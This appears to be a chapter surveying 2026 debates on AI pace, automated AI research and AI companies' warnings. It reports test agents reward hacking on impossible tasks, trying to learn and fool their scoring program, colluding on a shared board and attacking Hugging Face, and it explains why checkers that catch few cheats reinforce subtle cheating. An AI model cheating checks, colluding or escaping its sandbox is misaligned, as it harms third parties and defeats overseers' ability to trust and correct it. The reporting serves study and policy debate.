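Arvind Narayanan, one of the advisers to Bengio's international report, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will soon be able to replace most of the people a ruler depends on. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but gradually. They argue that separate limits apply to how fast new AI methods are invented, how fast products that use them are developed, and how fast people and organizations adopt those products. A new model may take months to build, while a hospital or ministry may need years to test a product based on it, retrain its staff and change its rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

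In the world they describe, people and organizations remain in control, and supervising AI becomes a growing part of people's jobs. They reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. If they are right, human officers and officials could still refuse a would-be dictator's orders for many years, and voters would have time to respond to each change. AI's rapid progress in mathematics and programming by late 2026 does not refute their view, because their main claim is about how organizations adopt AI. In a November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, they accepted that capabilities would keep improving quickly.

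A slow average rate of AI adoption offers less protection against a coup than against gradual disempowerment. One army or security service could adopt AI much faster than most schools, courts and hospitals, which might still rely on people. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, so a plotter might need only that one institution. Armed forces are often slow to change their equipment, but a war or a rival's progress can make them hurry, which is the situation Davidson and colleagues fear most.

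Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose drastic measures to keep AI under control, such as restricting advanced models to a few approved organizations. They argue that this would make society more fragile. If thousands of businesses and public services depend on two or three suppliers, one flaw or successful attack can disrupt them all, and the suppliers gain power over everyone else. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand failures and recover from them, for example with better computer security. They admit that their predictions are uncertain, but argue that if AI turned out to be a normal technology, drastic intervention would do great harm, partly by increasing inequality.

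Resilience works best against failures that people can recover and learn from, such as a power cut or a wave of fraud. A dictator with an obedient AI army might not give anyone that chance. So the argument for resilience is strong against putting all advanced AI under one authority, but weaker against limiting what any single authority may do with it.

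## The warnings of 2026 about AI that builds AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to change society over decades, which would give people time to adapt. In the summer and autumn of 2026, many researchers at the leading companies warned that people might have far less time, because AI had begun to do the research that produces better AI. Good had described this feedback loop in 1965. The new warnings included measurements, and they followed an incident in which hundreds of AI agents worked together on something nobody had asked them to do.

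### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI began testing how well AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another organization that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand full records of what individual agents had done and written.

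The trouble started when OpenAI unintentionally gave some agents tasks that nobody could complete, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce a passing answer without doing the task. But their written reasoning shows that they mistakenly expected the scoring program to check how they had got the answer. So they tried to learn how the scoring program worked and how to falsify the records of their actions. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scoring.

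The agents also divided the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some persuaded other agents to run experiments that were likely to ruin those agents' chances of passing. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they expected the research on cheating to be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

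The 1,200 agents were a small share of all those in the tests, but the others may never have found the message board, so this is weak evidence of how they would have behaved if they had. At the height of the attack, 533 agents were using the board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in.

This is stronger evidence of misalignment than the earlier laboratory demonstrations, because nobody had told the agents to reach a goal at all costs and the victim was a real company. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems seek power over people. Whenever the agents' reasoning mentioned falsifying records, the aim was to fool the scoring program, not a human reader. The investigation did not cover what agents later did to OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published findings, although the investigators reported any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

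In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. The agents involved were fairly easy to study because they wrote out their plans in plain language and did not try to hide their reasoning, but investigators may have less of this evidence in a future incident.

### A letter from 1,134 employees

On 28 July, soon after the attack became public, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve too quickly for people to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

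The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Boaz Barak, who had warned about concentrated power the same month. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted governments to make sure that slowing down would be possible later. As Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

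That makes the letter more modest than the pause letter of 2023, and more practical. Hassabis had objected that, under the earlier letter, only the signatories would have stopped and nobody could have checked on the others. The employees were asking for a way to check. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment published with the letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and the dangerous system may still arrive almost as soon. If every company can see that the others have slowed down too, each one loses much less.

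The letter asked the government to act, however, and committed the companies that endorsed it to nothing. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had become chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like the companies to start designing such arrangements themselves without waiting for the government. The companies also have more freedom than the letter implies. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models by late September, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

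The employees did not mention concentrated power. But anyone who can slow down every AI developer has power over all of them, and the letter leaves open who should have that power.

### Coxon's resignation and the estimates that followed

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years pre-training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) quotes his charge that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

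Coxon did not call the companies' safety work a sham, but he thought it was inadequate for the pressure they were under, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains. Researchers saw the danger and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone, a complaint about power as much as safety. He thought preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", a phrase quoted by NDTV.

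He told Axios that he left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, so he had nothing to gain by making the company's technology sound powerful. *Scoop* (2026), the Axios article, reported that his post had more than 115 million views within a day. Fortune (2026) counted his exit as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at the leading companies since 2023.

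He got this attention partly because Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. Two days after the resignation, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano had also given a warning. Christiano is a safety researcher who advises the US government and had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Hinton's estimate also circulated again, including in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The four statements are about different events and periods.

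| Who | Wording | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, on what AI developers believe | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Extinction | To about 2030 |
| Hubinger | ">10% within the next decade" | Extinction | Ten years |
| Christiano | "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" | Loss of control | Undefined |
| Hinton | 10% to 20% | Extinction | None given |

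Coxon gave no probability, and his sentence describes what other people believe. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly across the decade, only about four percentage points would come before the end of 2030. Hinton's figure is hard to compare with either, because 15% over ten years is far more alarming than 15% over a century. Christiano's event is also broader than the others, since people could permanently lose control of AI and still survive.

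None of these statements came with a calculation, so they are best treated as informed judgements. Hubinger also said he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI repeatedly improves itself, so his 10% estimate depends on systems nobody has built.

Hubinger wrote of Anthropic that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Christiano said that OpenAI was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, according to a summary of the *Guardian*'s report in AInauten's *OpenAI not on track to reduce risk of ‘catastrophic’ loss of control*. These statements deserve more weight than the percentages, because the head of an alignment team knows whether his company has a plan, while nobody can observe the probability of extinction.

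Bengio gave no new number, but he wrote in TIME on 9 September that it was "not too late" to choose a safer path, as BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* reported. A month later, he urged safety-minded staff to leave the AI companies.

### Bengio on why agents lie, cheat and coordinate

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published two days after the TIME article, offered an explanation of that summer's incidents. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, so the model picks up behaviour that serves those goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems, completing tasks in the outside world and pleasing the people who rate its answers. After training, the model keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming.

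The raters can be wrong, and Bengio notes that a model can flatter them, deceive them or leave them in the dark. This matters because training responds only to the score. Suppose a passing answer earns 1 point, an honest failure earns 0 and a cheat that the checker catches earns −1. If the checker catches a fraction c of all cheats, cheating earns on average

(1 − c) × 1 + c × (−1) = 1 − 2c

An honest attempt that succeeds 20% of the time earns an average reward of 0.2, so training favours cheating if the checker catches fewer than 40% of cheats. On an impossible task, an honest attempt earns nothing, so training favours cheating if the checker catches fewer than half.

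A penalty can also change which kind of cheating survives. A clumsy method that the checker catches 90% of the time earns an average reward of −0.8, while a subtle one that it catches 10% of the time earns 0.8, so training discourages the clumsy method and reinforces the subtle one. The developers then see less cheating, partly because the checker misses most of what remains.

Bengio similarly explains the coordination by arguing that agents with overlapping goals can each do better by sharing information. He also repeats the argument about instrumental goals and concludes that such behaviour could become more severe as models improve unless developers change how they train them.

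Much of this fits the July attack. The agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and spent days studying the scoring program. The recruits who ruined their own chances of passing fit less well, because an agent that cares only about its own score gains nothing by sacrificing it. Some had little to lose, as they had nearly used up the computing time for their task or expected to fail anyway, but that doesn't explain why they helped at all. They may have been imitating human writing, which often deals with loyalty to a group.

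Bengio presents all this as hypotheses, and nobody has yet traced the July behaviour to a particular part of training. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators of future incidents to ask which part of training caused the behaviour and to check whether the developer's planned fixes address that cause. To answer, investigators would need access to training records that companies normally keep secret.

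Bengio also addressed a concern that Gebru, Bender and their colleagues had raised in 2023, that describing software as a mind lets its makers escape blame. He wrote that "seek" and "try" are shorthand for what training produces, as when people say that a plant seeks sunlight. He did not mean these words to excuse the companies, which chose to train their models this way.

### How much AI research AI already does

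The most detailed warning of the year, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), came on 28 September. R&D stands for research and development. The 22 authors, who wrote in a personal capacity, include Hinton, Bengio, Andrew Barto, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Tom Davidson, who had co-written the report on AI-enabled coups.

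They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software improvements, such as better algorithms and training data, because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, while building a chip factory takes years.

Their main evidence comes from Anthropic. Between January 2025 and May 2026, the share of the company's approved code that AI wrote rose from low single digits to more than 80%. Writing code is only one part of research, so it is more significant that AI went from completing 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 to completing 26% in August.

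Two measurements don't show where the trend is going. If the share grows by another 25 percentage points in the next five months, it will reach 51% in January 2027. But new technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once most people have them. If the share follows a standard curve of that shape, the same two figures would put it at about 92% in January. Anthropic also made the measurements itself, and it had a reason to want an impressive number because it was preparing to sell stock to the public.

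By METR's measure, the length of software tasks that AI can complete had been doubling about every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months before that. If this continues, by the middle of 2028 AI could do research projects that take a person several months. But Chan and colleagues note that success on such tests doesn't always make real work faster, and that models still disobey instructions, misrepresent what they have done and fail at some debugging that experienced researchers can do.

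According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, some observers see the start of Good's feedback loop where others see ordinary improvements in tools, like accountants' move from paper to spreadsheets. The spreadsheet comparison works as long as people choose the problems and do the difficult steps, but it becomes less convincing as AI takes over whole projects.

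Hinton said in a post on 3 October that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many leading researchers had only recently begun to think one could happen soon. Dong reported on the post in *AI教父Hinton首篇RSI论文*, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

### From thousands of researchers to millions

A leading AI company employs thousands of researchers. If AI could do their work at expert level, the company could run as many copies as its computers allowed. Chan and colleagues estimate the number from tokens, the fragments of words that a language model produces one at a time. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher a working day:

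10¹³ ÷ 500,000 = 20 million

They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models, although a more capable model might be larger or need to reason for longer. It also assumes that all of the company's capacity for running models would go to this AI, leaving none for customers. With a tenth of that capacity, the central figure would still be 2 million.

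Having a thousand times as many researchers would not make progress a thousand times faster. They would duplicate one another's work, and the easy discoveries would soon run out. Good had not dealt with this in 1965. Chan and colleagues do so with a model that economists use for innovation. If A is the quality of AI software and AI does all the research, then

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much progress extra researchers add, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. The ratio λ/β is called r. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires, and slows down if r is below 1.

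An earlier analysis of three areas of AI research by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging its results gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months, and with these values each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does now. If the sign of the difference between λ and β were reversed, each doubling would take about 1.31 times as long as the last, and the same nine doublings would take more than 12 years.

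The evidence does not firmly rule out the slow case. For two of the three areas, the range of plausible values for r extends below 1. The historical data also come from years when companies were rapidly buying more chips, so some of the progress that the analysis credits to researchers may have come from the chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, and including them would raise r.

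The formula also can't hold for long. If each doubling kept taking 76% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would happen in less than 19 months. Chan and colleagues accept that such models break down at extremes and that physical limits must eventually push r below 1, but nobody knows how much progress would happen before then.

### What could slow it down

The calculation assumes that only the supply of ideas limits research. Computing power is another limit, because researchers test ideas by running experiments, and millions of artificial researchers would have to share the same chips. An explosion driven by software alone seems impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. If small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models, the limit is much weaker. The companies have most of the data that could show which is true.

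Training data could run short too. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Developers have partly solved this for mathematics and programming by letting models learn from their own attempts that pass a check. AI research suits this method fairly well because an agent can change a program and quickly measure the result, while a biologist may wait weeks for an experiment.

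Tasks that AI can't do may matter more than either. Suppose AI did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. The project would take 74% as long, so it would go only 1.35 times as fast. With 90% of the work automated, it would go ten times as fast, and with 99%, a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks, which are likely to be the hardest. On this calculation, Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26% would have made research only about a third faster.

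Some work also takes time no matter how clever the researcher is. A training run for a leading model can last three months or more, so only five would fit into the 17 months of the earlier calculation. Each generation would have to be about 3.5 times as good as the last to produce nine doublings. Developers can improve a model between large training runs, which loosens this limit. Progress could still be much too fast for a parliament to keep up with, but Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows that it can't become infinitely fast if each generation takes a fixed time to build, however large the improvements are.

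Chan and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop is possible and consistent with the evidence. They judge that AI has not yet made research productive enough to start the loop, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

### How a small lead could become a large one

Chan and colleagues connect the two warnings when they discuss what would happen if the loop did begin. They argue that checks on power work only "while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". For example, regulators can hold a company to account when they can understand what it is doing, and a country can deter a rival whose weapons are roughly as good as its own.

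A rapid acceleration could end this even if no developer gained a longer head start. Suppose one developer is four months ahead of another, which is about how far open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in May 2026. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is less than twice as efficient as its rival's. At ten times that pace, efficiency would double almost nine times in four months, and the leader's software would be nearly 500 times as efficient.

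That doesn't make the leader 500 times as powerful, because a state still needs factories to build drones, and scientific experiments and supply chains take time. But hacking requires mostly software, so a state with a modest lead in AI could gain a decisive lead in hacking first. A rival that saw this coming might threaten or attack the leader while it still could. The expectation of an intelligence explosion could therefore be dangerous even if the explosion never happened.

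Similar gaps could open inside a country. If a president's agencies had the new system and the legislature and courts did not, the officials responsible for oversight might not be able to follow what the agencies were doing. A few people with secret access to their company's best model could use it to persuade or mislead the board. As the coups report had argued, a government that automated its work would also need the consent of fewer people.

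Automating AI research would also weaken the protection against misaligned AI. Human researchers can notice that a model has learned the wrong goal, and they can refuse an order or tell the public. The employees who signed the July letter had influence partly because their companies still needed them. If AI systems did the research, fewer people would understand it well enough to find a fault, and a misaligned system could pass its goals on to the next generation. There would also be fewer people to notice if a chief executive tried to build a secretly loyal AI.

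Several things could make the outcome milder. AI might become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it surpassed humans at everything else, which would give society more time. Rivals might quickly copy the leader's methods, and AI could also speed up safety research.

### Three groups of proposals

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare in advance for an intelligence explosion, because it might happen faster than governments usually write laws. Their proposals fall into three groups.

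1. **Finding out what is happening.** Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they supervise AI researchers and what goes wrong. Independent auditors could test systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company as inspectors do at nuclear power stations.
2. **Steering and limiting the acceleration.** Governments could require safety measures before a company expands automated research, limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and prepare ways to stop particular work in a data centre. They could require some systems to run on networks with no outside connection. Countries would share reports of incidents, negotiate agreements and develop ways to verify them.
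3. **Preparing society.** Governments would write emergency plans, pay for defences such as medical countermeasures, and require that AI systems follow the law. Citizens, civil society and the separate branches of government would get AI tools of their own to detect and challenge unlawful uses.

The first group is the easiest to justify. Better data would help even if no explosion is coming, because outside researchers need to know how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labour to estimate r. Companies already have these figures. Reporting would also expose some attempts to keep the strongest systems for a few people.

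The second group is riskier because it gives governments the power to stop research. The paper warns that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except one it favoured, creating the concentration of power the rule was meant to prevent. It is also hard to write a rule that takes effect when an intelligence explosion begins, because, as the paper acknowledges, nobody has a precise way to define one. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the institute where Chan works, describes one measure as a "speed limit on capabilities growth". Enforcing that limit would require measuring software progress, and researchers don't yet agree on how to do so.

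The third group deals most directly with concentrated power. A legislature could use its own AI to examine what a president's agencies were doing, but only if its system was nearly as good as theirs. After a rapid acceleration, even a system only a few months old might not be good enough.

### Leaky sandboxes

In *Fortune* on 1 October, LeCun attributed the summer's incidents to leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software, rather than to a deeper danger. If he is right, the remedy is better engineering, and the incidents provide little evidence about whether AI will escape human control.

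He is partly right. The agents could not have attacked Hugging Face if OpenAI had kept them isolated, and Chan and colleagues themselves recommend isolated networks. The attack also fits his old claim that AI systems have no built-in wish to dominate.

But a leak explains only how the agents got out, not why hundreds of them attacked another company after recognizing that this was outside their task. An ordinary program in a badly sealed sandbox usually carries on with its work. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Isolation also protects people only during tests, because customers want agents that can use email, websites and bank accounts, and an agent that does AI research needs access to the company's computers.

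LeCun expects future systems to have more controllable designs, but those designs would have to arrive before the present one becomes much more powerful.

### Science fiction

Michael I. Jordan, a prominent statistician and machine learning researcher at Berkeley, has dismissed superintelligence as science fiction. The most frightening estimates of 2026 depend on a superintelligent machine, which nobody has built. Hubinger made the same point when he called the risk from present models low.

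Much of what AI could do by then had also been science fiction in 2015, including proving famous theorems and writing most of a company's software. More importantly, a system can be dangerous without surpassing people at everything, as Bengio replied to Melanie Mitchell in 2023. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from superintelligent. Jordan's objection is strong against confident predictions of extinction within a few years, but much weaker against the proposal that companies should report how much of their research AI is doing.

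### Slow institutions

In a November essay, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made the objection that deals most closely with the new evidence. The essay describes a "missing quadrant" in responses to AI, the position of people who think AI will transform society but don't expect a superintelligence to remake it. The three take the automation of AI research seriously, but they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on capabilities.

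They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results a program can check and its performance on open-ended ones. This matters for the feedback loop because AI research includes both. A program can easily check whether a change makes a model train faster, but not which research question is worth a year's work. If AI remains weak at open-ended tasks, research will still go only as fast as people can do them, as in the calculation where the last 10% of the work limits the overall speed.

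Chan and colleagues' evidence is compatible with this. They say learning from automatic checks may not work in every field, and that they have no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. The two groups also share some recommendations, since Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

The claim that organizations change slowly is least convincing for AI companies. Anthropic went from 1% to 26% in five months, because its staff understand the technology and face strong competition. Slow institutions elsewhere would delay AI's effects on most people's work, but they would also delay the laws, inspections and defences meant to restrain AI companies.

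## The dispute over warnings from inside AI companies

Hinton left Google in 2023 before he warned the public about AI. By autumn 2026 many of the loudest warnings came from people who were still building it, including the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. Some critics thought they should resign. Others suspected them of using the warnings to advertise their products or keep competitors out.

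### Staying and leaving

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he founded Anthropic although he thought AI was dangerous. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, and is not fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. A careful company can therefore, in his view, leave the world safer than it would otherwise have been. Other companies can copy the safety methods it publishes, and they also compete with it for staff. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few such messages. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

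He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into racing towards both better safety practices and superintelligence. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because even the best current practices are far from adequate.

Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, concedes that researchers who stay can also see things that outsiders can't. He addressed the letter, published on 8 October, to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". His case for leaving starts from his own experience. He was slow to worry before 2023, which he attributes to motivated reasoning, or believing whatever let him go on with his work. He asked company researchers to consider honestly whether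 they wanted to be part of the race.

Anyone with a large salary and valuable shares has good reason to check for motivated reasoning, but finding a motive for a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. Bengio has an interest too, because his letter is partly a recruiting appeal for LawZero, which he says has just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

He also argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, and he rejects the claim that a responsible company must stay ahead of its rivals, or the United States ahead of China. In his view, no company and neither country is ready to build such AI safely. The disagreement is largely about how much difference a careful developer makes. If Amodei is right that good choices can make the risks "very small", then who builds superintelligence first matters a great deal, but if nobody can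 control it, whoever builds it first will lose along with everyone else.

The effect of resignations also depends on who leaves. If the most worried members of a safety team resign, the company can still train its next model, with fewer people inside to object. Resignations by the engineers who make its models more capable would delay the company more.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) agrees with Bengio that competition makes every company invest too little in safety, but he doesn't tell his former colleagues to follow him. He describes many of them as terrified by what they are building, afraid that if they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

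Benton was more concerned that nobody outside the companies can see their most advanced work. A company could go through an intelligence explosion, or lose control of its systems, without the public knowing, and he doubts that politicians will restrain what they can't see. He wants companies to disclose how quickly their models are improving, report near misses as well as accidents, and let outsiders check their safety plans. This is a good reason to work for an evaluator, but a weaker reason for everyone to leave the companies, because evaluators need insiders willing to explain what they are looking at.

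### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how far a group of misaligned agents would go. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

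He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares research on those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models deceive people and attack computers, so researchers could learn a lot from them in an extra year or two.

In September he proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step. On 30 November he went further and outlined a law. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts:

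1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing.** Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with employee-like access would check that safety measures worked as the company described.
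4. **A speed limit.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing.** Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still face lawsuits. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might then build AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible.

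Anthropic also adopted some measures without waiting for a law. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future ones more capable. It delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, began moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security work, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better ways to detect misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

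### How much time a waiting period buys

A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research s₁ times as fast as people working alone, and the new one makes it s₂ times as fast. A wait of W days then costs

W × (1 − s₁/s₂) days

If the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one triples it, a 75-day wait costs only 25 days.

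Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a far more detailed model for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, and its postponed pre-training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are middle values from very wide ranges. Lifland supports the longer wait but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, so he wants an immediate pause and negotiations with China.

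Häggström was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). In September he had compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. His comparison leaves out Amodei's hope that the extra time would let researchers see further ahead, but 14 days is very little time even for that.

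### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Ng and LeCun had called similar proposals in 2023. He argued that large companies with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses use (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

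This objection is weaker than it was in 2023, because Amodei would exempt companies far from the frontier. But his plan could still protect the leaders. A waiting period slows Anthropic and any company trying to overtake it equally, which tends to preserve the current ranking. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on China, which would help US companies keep their lead over foreign ones.

In September Sacks had complained that the companies did not need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. A single company can slow down without permission, as Anthropic's November measures show. But Benton points out that companies that agreed to slow down together could be liable under antitrust law, so they need the government's help for the kind of slowdown most likely to last.

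Critics on the left have the same suspicion but want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks it is foolish to say AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but argues that the September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what they would require of its rivals.

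Karpf's best point is that embedded evaluators lack the government backing that bank supervisors have. The government requires banks to accept supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf argues that an evaluator who works at Anthropic as the company's guest, and earns a fifth as much as the person at the next desk, will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

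Amodei's November plan answers part of this criticism by requiring the evaluators by law. Benton left Anthropic for an evaluator, the opposite of the move Karpf expects. But his move is a sign of how small the field is, since an evaluator may have to judge former colleagues.

### Who gets access

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, makes an objection that would apply even if every executive were sincere. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he argues that a company that decides who may use the best models is governing the technology as well as making it.

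Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

The events of November made his objection more pressing. VandeHei and Allen write that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI believe their strongest internal models are too dangerous to release. Keeping such a model inside the company may prevent outsiders from misusing it, but it also means that only a small group can use it. Davidson and colleagues had warned that such exclusive access could help someone seize power.

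Konwinski's remedy is a research commons, in which governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for computers that independent scientists could use for frontier research. He compares it to the early internet, which stayed open because engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it to let people build on it without permission. He admits that a commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. Its managers would also have to decide who could use a dangerous model, which is the same kind of power the companies hold now, though a public body could at least explain its decisions and hear appeals.

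### The marketing charge

A company that warns its product may become too powerful to control is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that self-improving AI might make a loss of control more likely, and also reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Quartz called Amodei's January 2026 essay "a positioning statement" as well as a threat assessment. After he announced the 14-day wait, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report that Parekh cites. One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not expect the wait to cost the company much.

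Some people gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell, which marketing does not explain. Benton notes that Evan Hubinger, his former manager, had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made money. Bengio writes that AI researchers predicted most of the recent harms years or even decades ago. He agrees with the chief executives about the danger but criticizes their actions. After Altman told the UN Security Council that "we have a choice in front of us", Bengio replied that the chief executives' actions "are not the actions of leaders who truly believe they have a choice".

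### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories write that Anthropic itself warns of self-improving AI escaping human control and concentrating power in a few hands, "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

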